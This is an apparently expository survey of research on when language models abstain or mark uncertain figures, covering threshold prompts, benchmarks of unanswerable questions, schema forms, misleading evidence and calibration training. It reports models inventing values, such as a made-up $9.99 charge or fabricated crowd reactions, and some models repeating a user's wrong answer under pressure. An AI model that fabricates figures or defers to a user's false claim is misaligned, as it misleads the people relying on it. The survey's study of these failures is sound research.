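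For comparison, Moon gave the four released small models 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified. None abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%. OLMo 3 looked the most cautious, answering only 24 questions at 75%, but all 24 answers were wrong.

Larger models may be better at following a threshold, but these studies also used different questions and graders, and Wang and colleagues found almost no response to the threshold in several fairly capable commercial models. A good score doesn't show that a model follows the threshold either. At $t = 0.75$, OLMo 2 32B scored better than it would have by always abstaining, but its abstention rate went from 40% to 36% to 37% as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

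### When the user insists on a number

Earlier turns in a conversation can matter as much as an explicit instruction. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) collected wrong answers that four open models had given from memory, then asked the questions again with passages supplied and search switched off. In some runs, a user added, "I'm certain the answer is [the model's wrong answer]. Please confirm it."

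When the passages were on topic but lacked the answer, such pressure raised abstention by 41 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and 21 points in Qwen3.5. Gemma 4's rate hardly changed, and Nemotron almost never abstained under any wording.

Pagadala and colleagues caution that the request to confirm, rather than the pressure, may have caused the abstentions. A model that finds no support in the passages may reply that it can't confirm the claim, which counts as an abstention. The experiment changed the speaker and the wording together, so it can't separate these explanations. The claims were also always wrong. If someone insisted on CERN's correct figure of 2,660 and supplied a memo without it, the models might reply "cannot confirm" just as often, and the marker wouldn't help distinguish wrong claims from correct ones.

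Users' insistence on a wrong answer also lowered accuracy when the passages contained the correct one. The accuracy of gpt-oss fell from 95% to 82%, more often because it abstained than because it agreed with the user. Nemotron fell from 73% to 40% and repeated the user's wrong answer 49% of the time.

With the same unhelpful passages, however, Gemma's abstention fell by 32 points when the assistant's previous turn confidently stated "The answer is" followed by the wrong value. Most of the answers that replaced those abstentions repeated the wrong value. Users who ask for doubtful figures to be marked only after getting an unqualified figure may therefore get fewer markers than users who ask at the start.

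### What "mark anything you cannot verify" can achieve

None of these researchers tested that exact sentence. It is closest to plain permission, because it names a marker but gives no cut-off. Zong and colleagues measured capture and retention rates under plain permission on PopQA. The next table applies those rates to the running example of 100 figures, 40 of them wrong.

| Model whose rates apply | Marked figures | Wrong among marked | Unmarked figures | Wrong among unmarked |
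|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 29 | 66% | 71 | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67 | 52% | 33 | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | nearly 100 | 40% | almost none | |

A user who asks for markers can expect more of them. With Gemini or GPT-5 mini, the unmarked figures would also be more reliable than without the request, but 15 to 30% of them would still be wrong. The user couldn't predict from the instruction alone whether the model would mark a quarter of the figures or all of them.

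Asking a model to mark figures it cannot verify differs from the experiments in two ways. The model hedges rather than abstains, so a needless marker may lead the user to check a number unnecessarily but doesn't withhold it. The instruction is also about verification, so a model without a search tool that follows it literally could mark every figure. Asking the model to mark figures it thinks may be wrong would avoid that ambiguity. Adding "if you are less than 90% sure" probably won't let the user control how many markers appear.

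### Applying the threshold outside the model

A user or developer who wants to control how many answers are marked can ask for a confidence score with every answer, then have a spreadsheet or program mark those that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold then increases the number of markers, regardless of how the model would have interpreted the rule.

Wang and colleagues used stated confidence to decide which answers to withhold on Humanity's Last Exam. At penalties of 10 and above, this improved the average score of all ten models, but all ten still scored below 0, worse than if they had always abstained. The models' stated confidence was far too high. Qwen3-Next's, for example, averaged 94%, with a calibration error of 82 points. GPT-5 nano came closest to 0, but its average confidence was 51%, so the rule must have withheld nearly all its answers.

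The cut-off that Zong and colleagues used avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. A user could mark the least confident 30% of figures without trusting the percentages themselves. This only works if the scores vary, though, and several of the models Moon tested gave scores of at least 90% for nearly every answer.

Moon used the corrected ratings behind the earlier risk-coverage points. Each rating starts as the token probability that a model gives to "True" rather than "False" when it sees its own answer in a fresh chat. On the penalty scale, where always abstaining scores 0, the results for the 12 versions were:

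| t | Coverage with the "I abstain" line | Coverage with the outside threshold | Score with the line | Score with the outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.05 | 0.01 |

The outside threshold was clearly better at 0.5, but the difference at 0.75 could be chance. The threshold's advantage seems to come from answering a suitable number of questions rather than from choosing better ones. When Moon made both methods answer the same number of questions, their accuracy didn't differ detectably. On Gemini, too, plain permission and the cut-off on stated confidence had nearly the same coverage and J.

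Without the correction, the outside threshold at 0.75 did worse than always abstaining. The correction also requires a fair number of known answers. For OLMo 3, the score was still below 0 with 100 known answers but rose above 0 with 200.

The questions with known answers must resemble the new ones. When Moon corrected the scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied them to PopQA, the models answered 29% of the questions at $t = 0.75$ and scored −0.26. Going from PopQA to TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line at $t = 0.5$. Similarly, a cut-off based on the headcounts of famous organisations could leave too many wrong figures unmarked for obscure ones.

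## Missing values, missing evidence and questions without an answer

A "cannot verify" marker is always correct when a question has no answer, such as when someone asks for the CERN headcount and the memo leaves it out. Testers can easily produce many such questions by deleting a fact or asking about something invented. A test also needs similar questions that do have answers, as controls, to detect a model that marks everything.

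### Twenty datasets that call for abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on opinion or have an answer that changed after training. Others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much prednisone to give it when the prescription is 5 mg per kg. Most of the questions aren't about numbers, but two of the datasets consist of arithmetic problems. The researchers made one of these by deleting everything before the final question in school problems from GSM8K.

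A small Llama model judged whether each reply was an abstention. Its instructions defined abstention broadly, so a number with a sufficient caveat counted. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Its prompt also included a label for whether the question called for abstention, with a warning that the label could be wrong. Including this label may have made the tested models look better at choosing when to abstain.

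The 2025 results cover models such as GPT-4o and o1, so they are now mainly of historical interest. On average, GPT-4o abstained on 69% of the questions where it should have, and o1 on 66%. Size made almost no difference among the Llama 3.1 models, which scored 66%, 64% and 68% at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

The more lasting result comes from comparing two models with versions of themselves trained to reason at length:

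| Model | Abstained when it should | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 71% | 75% |
| s1.1 32B, the same model after reasoning training | 43% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B, the same model after reasoning training | 46% | 81% |

Kirichenko and colleagues describe the average drop in abstention as 24%, which the table shows to be 24 percentage points. On the two arithmetic sets, R1 Distill's accuracy fell slightly from above 97%, so abstaining less often didn't lead to more correct answers there. The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final reply.

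The test may exaggerate the effect. The researchers cut off the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and made the model give its final answer. For s1.1, they began that answer with the words "Final Answer:", which does little to encourage "I don't know". OpenAI's o1, which ran without these interventions, abstained on 95 to 96% of the stripped GSM8K problems at every level of reasoning effort. Reasoning models can evidently detect that an arithmetic problem is missing its numbers.

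On most datasets, nearly all of a model's abstentions fell on questions that called for one, so needless abstention was rare by the researchers' measure. For the stripped GSM8K problems, this does mean few false alarms, because the complete versions were also included. The measure is weaker evidence when a dataset has few answerable questions. If a model abstained on 60 of 90 unanswerable questions and 3 of 10 answerable ones, 95% of its abstentions would be correct, but it would have declined to answer 30% of the answerable questions.

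*PhantomBench* includes newer models, up to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and finds that even frontier models describe things that don't exist, especially when the question assumes they do. Six small open models took the full test. On average, they failed to abstain on 16% of questions that asked whether the thing existed and on 33% of those that asked what it meant. Models that abstained more on invented things also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a good score may partly reflect general caution.

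### Unsolvable problems that models tried to solve

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked more closely at how five open reasoning models work through maths problems with a flaw, such as a deleted condition or an undefined operation. They prompted the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. One model, asked to work out the saving on an appliance sold through a television advertisement, made up a handling charge of $9.99 and used it to calculate an answer of 6.

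R1-Distill-Llama-8B's most common failure was to keep reasoning until it reached the length limit, which happened on 55% of the flawed problems. It invented an answer to 28% and abstained on the other 17%.

To test whether the models had detected the flaw, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at several points and asked for an immediate answer. More than half of the replies that had reached the length limit could have ended in "I don't know" at one of these points. The models could also often explain the flaw, but only after being told that the problem was unanswerable, so this doesn't show that they had detected it unaided. A simple classifier applied to the models' activations provides better evidence. By the end of the reasoning, it could tell flawed problems from sound ones with more than 80% accuracy for most of the models.

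"Err knowingly" is still a little strong. When interrupted, the models were less confident in "I don't know" on problems where they later failed than on problems where they abstained. They seem to have had some sign of the flaw in the problems they failed, but a weaker one than in those where they abstained.

Liu and colleagues then used the classifier as an alarm. When it judged a problem likely to be flawed, they inserted a strict instruction not to guess and let the model stop early. These are the results for 284 flawed problems and 284 sound ones:

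| Model | Abstained on flawed problems | Right on sound problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 62% → 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 70% → 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 70% → 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 67% → 65% |

Accuracy on answerable controls fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. That figure doesn't count every needless marker, because accuracy stays the same when the model abstains on an answerable problem it would have got wrong, but those abstentions don't harm the reader.

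Much of the improvement came from ending fruitless reasoning rather than preventing invented numbers. The share of flawed problems that received an invented answer fell from 28% to 16% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and only from 17% to 12% for Qwen3-8B. When the models could stop early but did not get the instruction, invented answers became more common, rising to 30% for Qwen3-8B. This supports the suspicion that cutting the reasoning short lowered abstention in the experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues.

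### The same question in prose and in a form

Programs that use language models often require a filled-in form instead of prose. A *schema* lists the form's fields and what each may contain, and the model returns the values in a format such as JSON. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested how the form affects abstention, using 40 social media posts that showed how many likes and replies they had but not what the replies said. The question was how people were reacting, which nobody could know from that input. The post and the question stayed the same while the format changed:

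1. **Prose.** The model answers in two to four sentences and can easily say that it has no replies to go on.
2. **A form with an escape value.** Fields with a fixed list of options include "insufficient_evidence", and text and list fields accept null, the standard code for an empty value.
3. **A form without one.** The model must choose a sentiment from the list, give a minimum number of themes and supply a representative reaction.

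The table shows how often the models made something up:

| Model | Prose | Form with escape value | Form without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

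The effect of the format is clearest in GPT-5.5, which invented a reaction in 1 of 40 attempts in prose, never when the form had an escape value, and every time when it didn't. A form without an escape value forces the model to guess, and anyone reading the resulting database will see "mixed" with no sign that the model had nothing to base it on.

Haiku and Opus scored low on the last form mostly because they refused to fill it in, Haiku all 40 times and Opus 39 times out of 53. Refusing is honest, but a program expecting the form will treat the reply as an error.

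Usman concludes that the form causes fabrication. That fits GPT-5.5 well but the nine open models less so, because on average they already made things up in 91% of their prose answers, and in 94% of answers when an escape value was available. An escape value only helps if the model would have abstained in the first place.

Five of the open models also ran under *constrained decoding*, which prevents a model from writing anything the form doesn't allow. They could still choose "insufficient_evidence" or null, but in about 200 attempts none did so for sentiment, themes or reaction. They used the escape value 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. Usman interprets this as models using it only where they don't have to give up an answer. But nine of the 12 cases came from one model, so the pattern may be specific to that model.

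A written instruction doesn't reliably make up for a form with no escape value. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. With such a form, the same instruction made no difference to four of six models, including GPT-5.5, though each model had only ten attempts.

### Fields with no room for a disclaimer

A second set of inputs was 20 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing when it answered in prose or when the form had an escape value, but it invented something in every form without one. In those forms, it chose a customer sentiment, such as "frustrated", all 20 times and made up complaints 3 times. It never made up a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field.

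The three Claude models invented nothing on any of the tickets, although Sonnet had invented a crowd's reaction 90% of the time. A low rate of invention on one kind of form is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another.

When the tickets included a transcript, all four commercial models filled in every required field correctly, 20 times out of 20, so the refusals weren't blanket caution. But the required fields had no escape value, so this control can't show whether a model would overuse one when the answer is available.

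Usman didn't test any numeric fields. The same problem should occur there, because a field that accepts only numbers, like a fixed list of sentiments, leaves no room for a disclaimer. A model filling in "staff_2019" can't write "about 2,660" or "not stated in the memo". If null isn't allowed either, it must enter a number or break the required format. It might enter 0 as a placeholder, which a program could mistake for a real count. Whether models invent numbers as readily as sentiments is an open question, since a sentiment comes from a short list and a headcount doesn't.

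A simple fix is to let the number be null and add a second field for the reason, much as the HL7 codes do for missing medical data. The results for open models suggest that this will not be enough for every model. A developer can test a model by having it fill in the same form with and without the figure in the source document, then counting invented numbers and needless nulls.

### How extraction benchmarks score a blank

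Extraction benchmarks test forms that do contain numbers. The model receives a document and a schema, and the benchmark compares its output with a reference. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a field that has a value, one that is explicitly null and one that is missing from the output. An error is an *omission* if the reference has a value but the field is missing from the output, and a *hallucination* if the reference is null but the model gives a value. Counts must match exactly, while amounts can have a tolerance, such as 0.1%.

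These labels depend on what the document says, not on whether a number is true, so a correct 2,660 entered from memory is labelled a hallucination if the memo omits it. That label is right for someone who needs to know what the memo contains, but it would be a mistake to count the number as false when testing whether markers track error.

*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated benchmark of the same name, treats blanks differently. It counts a field missing from a system's output as null and gives credit if the document leaves that field blank. A system that returned nothing would score 60% on a form with 100 single-value fields, 60 of them blank. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues work at LlamaIndex, whose own product ranks first on the benchmark.

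A missing field is also poor evidence that a model was unsure. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on short documents and 27.9% on those over 50 pages, and scores fell on long documents mainly because systems dropped whole records. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish null fields from missing ones, which helps to separate these losses from abstentions.

For a single-value field, Zhang and colleagues' scoring rule penalizes an invented number and a needless null equally. As with right-or-wrong grading of mixed question sets, a system therefore gains on average by entering any number that is more likely to be right than a blank, even if the number has a 70% chance of being wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe inventing values for blank fields as the characteristic failure on dense forms, but their score gives no extra penalty for it. The single pass rate in Ferguson and colleagues' main results doesn't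 either, since it pools hallucinations, omissions and misread values.

Some outputs contain no usable fields. Ferguson and colleagues found that six frontier models produced valid forms in only 51% of attempts, and never for financial filings with 369 fields. Constrained decoding, which is supposed to guarantee a valid form, lowered the rate to 37%, partly because the providers' systems rejected complicated schemas. The researchers suggest that the rate also fell because a strict form may prevent a struggling model from skipping a field or entering null, as it otherwise could.

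### When the supplied evidence is wrong

A document can also contain a false figure. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared missing with misleading evidence, using three small open models and questions from two standard datasets. Each question came with five passages. In the "missing" version, none contained the answer, while in the "misleading" version, one gave a plausible wrong answer in place of the right one, such as 1997 instead of 2017 for Mount Etna's last eruption. Most replacements were names. Some were years or other numbers, but Setiawan doesn't report results for those separately.

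When told to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information, the models answered at most 1% of the questions if the evidence was missing, but 42% if it was misleading. Of the answers given with misleading evidence, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were right.

The models were essentially following their instructions, because the passages contained enough information to answer, even though it was wrong. An "insufficient evidence" marker can flag gaps in a source but can't be expected to flag its errors. If a memo gives CERN's 2019 headcount as 2,531, a model that repeats the figure without a marker has reported the memo accurately.

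Setiawan tried four ways of getting the models to abstain and measured needless abstention on questions they could answer when the passages were good. Here, three of the five passages still supported the right answer:

| Method | Answered despite misleading evidence | Abstained needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58% | 2% |
| Abstain if the passages are insufficient | 42% | 9% |
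| Reason about sufficiency first | 38% | 12% |
| Compare with the model's answer from memory | 13% | 56% |
| Check the passages against that answer | 14% | 51% |

The last two methods also ask the model the question without any passages. If it answers confidently from memory, the first method abstains when that answer differs from the one given with the passages, and the second abstains when a separate model finds that a passage contradicts the answer from memory. Both catch many planted errors, but they also discard about half of the answers the model could have got right. For example, a model that had memorized CERN's 2015 headcount would reject a memo with the correct figure for 2019. If the model has memorized the same error that appears in the passage, neither method will detect it.

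When all five passages were good, even the simple instruction reduced the share of questions the models answered from 92% to 79%. Of the 378 answers that disappeared, 54% had been wrong and 46% right. Without the instruction, about 43% of all answers were wrong by a strict test of exact wording, so the instruction was only slightly better than chance at picking out errors.

### Labels for where a number came from

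A model can label the basis of each claim instead of marking doubt. Eliza and Rahman tested this with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout in *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* (2026). The models described 102 charts and labelled each claim "direct" if the input explicitly supported it, "derived" if it required a calculation or inference, and "speculative" if it relied on outside information.

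For 76 of the charts, the researchers could check the numbers in "direct" claims, those labelled as coming straight from the input, against the underlying data. Of 4,210 such numbers, 22.5% did not match any value in the data.

The match rate is a rough measure. A number counted as a match if it was within 2% or within 0.5 of *any* value in the data, whichever was wider, so the matching value could come from the wrong country or year. This margin is very wide for small values, so 0.7 would match 0.3. The measure can also miss correct numbers, because the instructions allowed "directly calculable" claims under the first label, and a correctly calculated difference may not appear in the data.

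In one version of the prompt, the models were told that supporting data existed but had been withheld. They saw the same image as before, yet GPT-5.4's average rating of the available evidence rose from 1.83 to 2.86 on a scale of 0 to 5. The share of "speculative" labels didn't clearly change for any model.

The researchers didn't check the numbers in "speculative" claims, so it is unknown how often the label was applied to correct numbers. If 77% of the numbers in those claims also matched the data, the labels wouldn't help readers decide which numbers to check.

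### Tracing figures to their source

An outside check doesn't depend on the model's account of its own work. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) applied one to papers by AI agents that had run their own experiments and whose files record the results they obtained. Unlike most of the evidence on markers, this study covers only numbers. People labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by whether each could be traced to the right result.

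About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A similar error for CERN would be to give 3,430, the total including fellows, as the number of staff. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files accepts 87 to 95% of these misattributed numbers. The chart study used this kind of check for its "direct" labels.

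Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that compares the words around a number with the description of each result in the files. It also tests whether nearby values would fit the claim equally well. The program certified 85 claims, and human reviewers judged 78 of them (92%) traceable.

But it certified only 23% of the claims it examined. Among the rest, the reviewers could still trace 57% in one sample and 72% in another. These rates give a rough idea of how "not certified" would perform as a marker. Out of 100 claims, the program would leave 23 unmarked, about 21 of them traceable. It would mark the other 77, of which 44 to 55 would be traceable too. That is an error capture rate of 92 to 95% and a correct-answer retention of only 28 to 32%, for a J of 0.20 to 0.27. (An "error" here is a number without the right source, which isn't always a false number.)

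The program's certificates are therefore more useful than its markers. A language model given the same files recognised more of the traceable numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend using the program and the model together, and having a person check uncertified numbers instead of treating them as false.

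## Training models to mark doubtful answers

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further, and this can change when the model expresses doubt. In an early attempt, R-Tuning (2024), researchers tested which training questions a model could answer, then trained it to express uncertainty on the others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, point out that labels showing what a model can answer are costly to collect and apply only to the version of the model that produced them. Later work has relied more on reinforcement learning, in which the model answers, a program scores the reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. TruthRL, for example, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which is the threshold rule at $t = 0.5$. None of the experiments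 in this section trained a model specifically on remembered numbers, although some of the maths tests have only whole-number answers.

### Four rewards for one marker

Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 11,000 trivia-style prompts. The prompt told it to write an "uncertain" marker whenever it doubted a fact and to finish with an answer. The marker therefore usually works as a hedge. The reward depends on whether the answer is right and whether the reply contains the marker:

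| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | −2 | 0 |

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, a marked reply earns $3.5p$ on average and an unmarked one earns $5p - 2(1-p)$. Marking pays when

$$3.5p > 5p - 2(1-p) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 3.5p < 2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 57\%.$$

A model with a 60% chance of being right about CERN's headcount should leave the figure unmarked, because doing so earns an average of 2.2 points, compared with 2.1 for marking it.

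Guo and colleagues report that the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59% across six sets of factual questions. Those percentages are really shares of *all* answers. Adding the matching figures for right answers (0.6% before training and 10% after) gives exactly the total share of replies with a marker. Dividing by the number of wrong and right answers gives a different picture:

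| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 18% | 29% |
| Wrong answers with a marker | 46% | 82% |
| Right answers with a marker | 3% | 36% |
| J | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Wrong among unmarked answers | 72% | 41% |

Training nearly doubled error capture but hardly changed J, because the model also marked more right answers. Readers are still better off, since an unmarked answer is now more likely to be right than wrong. The "before" column may overstate how well the untrained model's markers tracked errors. About 41% of that model's replies had no final answer line, and these presumably counted as wrong. If it often wrote the marker and then failed to answer, those replies would look like caught errors.

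The gain was larger on 1,100 held-out questions similar to the training data, where capture rose from 39% to 76% and J from 0.31 to 0.40. An earlier set of rewards gave 5 for a right answer left unmarked, 1 for a right answer marked, 0 for a wrong answer marked and −1 for a wrong answer left unmarked. Under these rewards, marking is worthwhile only when the answer has less than a 20% chance of being right. Training with them gave a lower capture of 61% but a higher J of 0.45. The higher J is weak evidence that the earlier rewards were better, because Guo and colleagues report the final recipe twice for the same model and number of held-out questions, once with a J of 0.40 and once with 0.33.

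They also describe a system that sends 88% of wrong answers (576 of 653) to a search step. This rate is higher than the marker's own capture rate because the system adds a probe that decides when to search. Only about 499 of the wrong answers in that test had a marker.

Two of the published examples involve numbers. Asked when England last won the World Cup, the trained model correctly answered 1966 but added a marker because it was unsure about the phrasing. Asked how many faults a show-jumper gets for a refusal, it answered 4 without a marker, but the reference answer was 3.

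### A reward for stating the true probability

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a confidence score after its answer. If the stated confidence is $s$, the reward is $2s - s^2$ for a right answer and $-s^2$ for a wrong one. When the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

$$p(2s - s^2) - (1-p)s^2 = 2ps - s^2 = p^2 - (s-p)^2.$$

The squared difference is zero only when $s = p$, so the expected reward is highest when the model states the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is 60%, the expected reward is 0.36 for stating 60%, 0.27 for stating 90% and 0.20 for stating 20%. The $p^2$ term also rewards the model for finding better answers, not just for stating accurate probabilities.

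Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same reward from the threshold rule. Take the scale that gives credit for abstaining, double it and subtract 1, so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $2t-1$. Suppose a program shows the answer when $s$ is above $t$ and abstains otherwise. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns

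$$\int_0^s 1\,dt + \int_s^1 (2t-1)\,dt = s + (s - s^2) = 2s - s^2,$$

and a wrong one earns $-s + (s - s^2) = -s^2$. A model trained this way is in effect preparing for every threshold at once, and the user can pick one later.

In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the model's calibration error over five sets of 500 questions fell from 0.41 to 0.12. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 50% fell from 90% to 3.5%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 35% to 38%. The calibration error ranged from 0.03 on Natural Questions to 0.21 on TriviaQA, where the model had become underconfident, getting 68% of answers right with an average confidence of about 48%. On MuSiQue, where questions require combining several facts, even the right answers had an average confidence of only 39%. Marking every answer with a confidence of 50% or below as doubtful would have caught every error on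 MuSiQue, but it would also have marked many right answers.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, another small open model, with this reward on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The answers are all positive whole numbers, but the model has to calculate them rather than recall them. The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers rose from 0.72 to 0.90. Ordinary training for correct answers raised it to 0.79 on its own, which accounts for some of the gain. GPT-5, which the researchers only prompted for its confidence, reached 0.71.

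The skill only partly carried over to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the trained model's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. But it answered just 6% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error was still 0.46. Marking answers with less than 50% confidence would have missed nearly half of its wrong answers. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill separate from knowledge. The higher AUROC supports that, but the model's confidence percentages on SimpleQA are unreliable.

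They also trained a version that states a confidence for each step of a solution, which is closer to what a reply with several figures needs. Only the final answers had labels, so they treated the lowest step confidence as the confidence of the whole solution. With GPT-5 as the judge, the AUROC for separating right steps from wrong ones rose from 0.62 to 0.79.

### Why training on thresholds failed at first

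Wu and colleagues first tried a more direct method, putting a random threshold in each prompt and applying the matching penalty for errors. The threshold hardly affected when the model abstained, and the model abstained too often even at $t = 0$, where abstaining gains nothing. They attributed this to noise from training on many thresholds at once.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more specific cause in October 2026. GRPO, the training algorithm used, samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight replies are wrong and four abstain:

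| | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
| Reward for abstaining | 0 | 0 |
| Group average | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Training signal for a wrong answer | −1 | −1 |
| Training signal for abstaining | +1 | +1 |

The penalty is nine times as large at the higher threshold, but the division cancels the difference. This happens whenever a group contains only two distinct rewards. If all the replies earn the same reward, the group gives no training signal. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can preserve the threshold's effect. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

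Their remedy, RLEC, leaves out the division. The penalty at $t = 0.99$ is then 99 points, so a few such questions would dominate the training. They therefore multiply all rewards by $(1-t)^b$ and raise $b$ gradually from 0 to 1. The factor is the same for every reply to a question, so the best choice for the model doesn't change. Abstention fluctuated sharply during training when $b$ was fixed at 0, and the model again failed to distinguish the thresholds when $b$ was fixed at 1.

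He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 maths and reading questions with thresholds up to 0.9. Across eight tests, the smaller model abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. Accuracy among the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 0.9 threshold.

The model also worked with thresholds that were not used in its training. On problems from AIME, a maths competition with whole-number answers, its abstention rate kept rising smoothly as the threshold increased from 0.90 to 0.95, and its accuracy generally met or exceeded the requested level.

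Results were much worse on factual recall, which is closer than competition maths to what a question about CERN's headcount requires. The larger model got 8.3% of SimpleQA Verified right when it had to answer everything. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the threshold by 36.8 points, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. A model whose accuracy stayed at 8.3% at every threshold would fall short by 37.5 points, so the abstentions apparently did very little to remove wrong answers in preference to right ones. They did improve the average score, which was −0.13 compared with −0.31 for ordinary training, but always abstaining would have scored 0.

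It is also unclear whether putting the threshold into training works better than training the model to state its confidence. He et al. compared RLEC, which trains with the threshold, with a model that was trained on the quadratic reward to state its confidence and had the threshold applied by a separate program. Averaged over the eight tests, the stated-confidence model scored higher at 4 billion parameters (0.17 against 0.15), and RLEC scored higher at 30 billion (0.19 against 0.15).

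### Training on a few thresholds

In the study that found small open models ignoring the threshold in their prompts, Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 7B to follow the threshold, using worked examples instead of rewards. For 2,276 TriviaQA questions, Moon estimated the chance that the model's answer was right, then trained it to answer only if that chance exceeded the stated threshold. Moon used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 in the training examples, and four thresholds for a second, later version.

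| Threshold | Questions answered, two thresholds in training | Questions answered, four thresholds in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% (unseen) | 64% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% (unseen) | 5% (unseen) |

The first version answered fewer questions at a threshold of 0.3 than at 0.5, when it should have answered more. It may have had trouble interpolating, since only 3.3% of its training examples at 0.9 called for an answer and it could simply learn to abstain there. The version trained on four thresholds got the order right and scored better than always abstaining at 0.4 and 0.6, which were not in its training data. Neither version clearly beat always abstaining at 0.75.

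The learned behavior was fragile in both models. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, the share of questions the first version answered at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 1% to 93 or 94%. The second version went to 93%. A user who asked for a short answer would have removed the model's caution without knowing it.

Moon also checked whether the first version had learned what it knows or only which questions are hard. A control trained on another model's labels chose when to abstain about as well, so OLMo had probably learned a general sense of difficulty. Markers based on that sense can still be useful, but they won't show that this particular model has memorized an outdated headcount for a famous organisation. But on Qwen2.5-7B, training on the model's own labels worked better than training on another model's, and the trained model beat always abstaining at the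 unseen 0.75, though Moon ran that experiment only once.

A threshold applied outside OLMo beat the version of OLMo trained on two thresholds when tested at $t = 0.3$, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75. The external threshold scored 0.11 on the penalty scale at $t = 0.5$ and 0.04 at $t = 0.75$. At $t = 0.9$ it did slightly worse than always abstaining.

### A trained policy against a filter

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches more directly, using Qwen3-14B and factual questions. They used reinforcement learning to train four versions of the model, three times each, to answer or say "IDK". They compared these with a filter that does not change the model. The filter works like Moon's outside threshold and uses 500 known answers to correct the model's ratings of its own answers. They also trained a separate selector on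 8,000 graded answers to do the same filtering.

The tests used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the reinforcement learning had not included. Scores are points per 100 questions on the scale where a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one $-t$:

| Method | TriviaQA: score | Coverage | Wrong among answered | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with the threshold in its prompt | −14.1 | 79% | 43% | −27.9 |
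| Best version trained by reinforcement learning | 0.9 | 28% | 22% | −2.3 |
| Filter on the original model | 2.4 | 20% | 23% | −3.1 |
| Trained selector | 4.2 | 31% | 15% | −1.2 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | | 0 |

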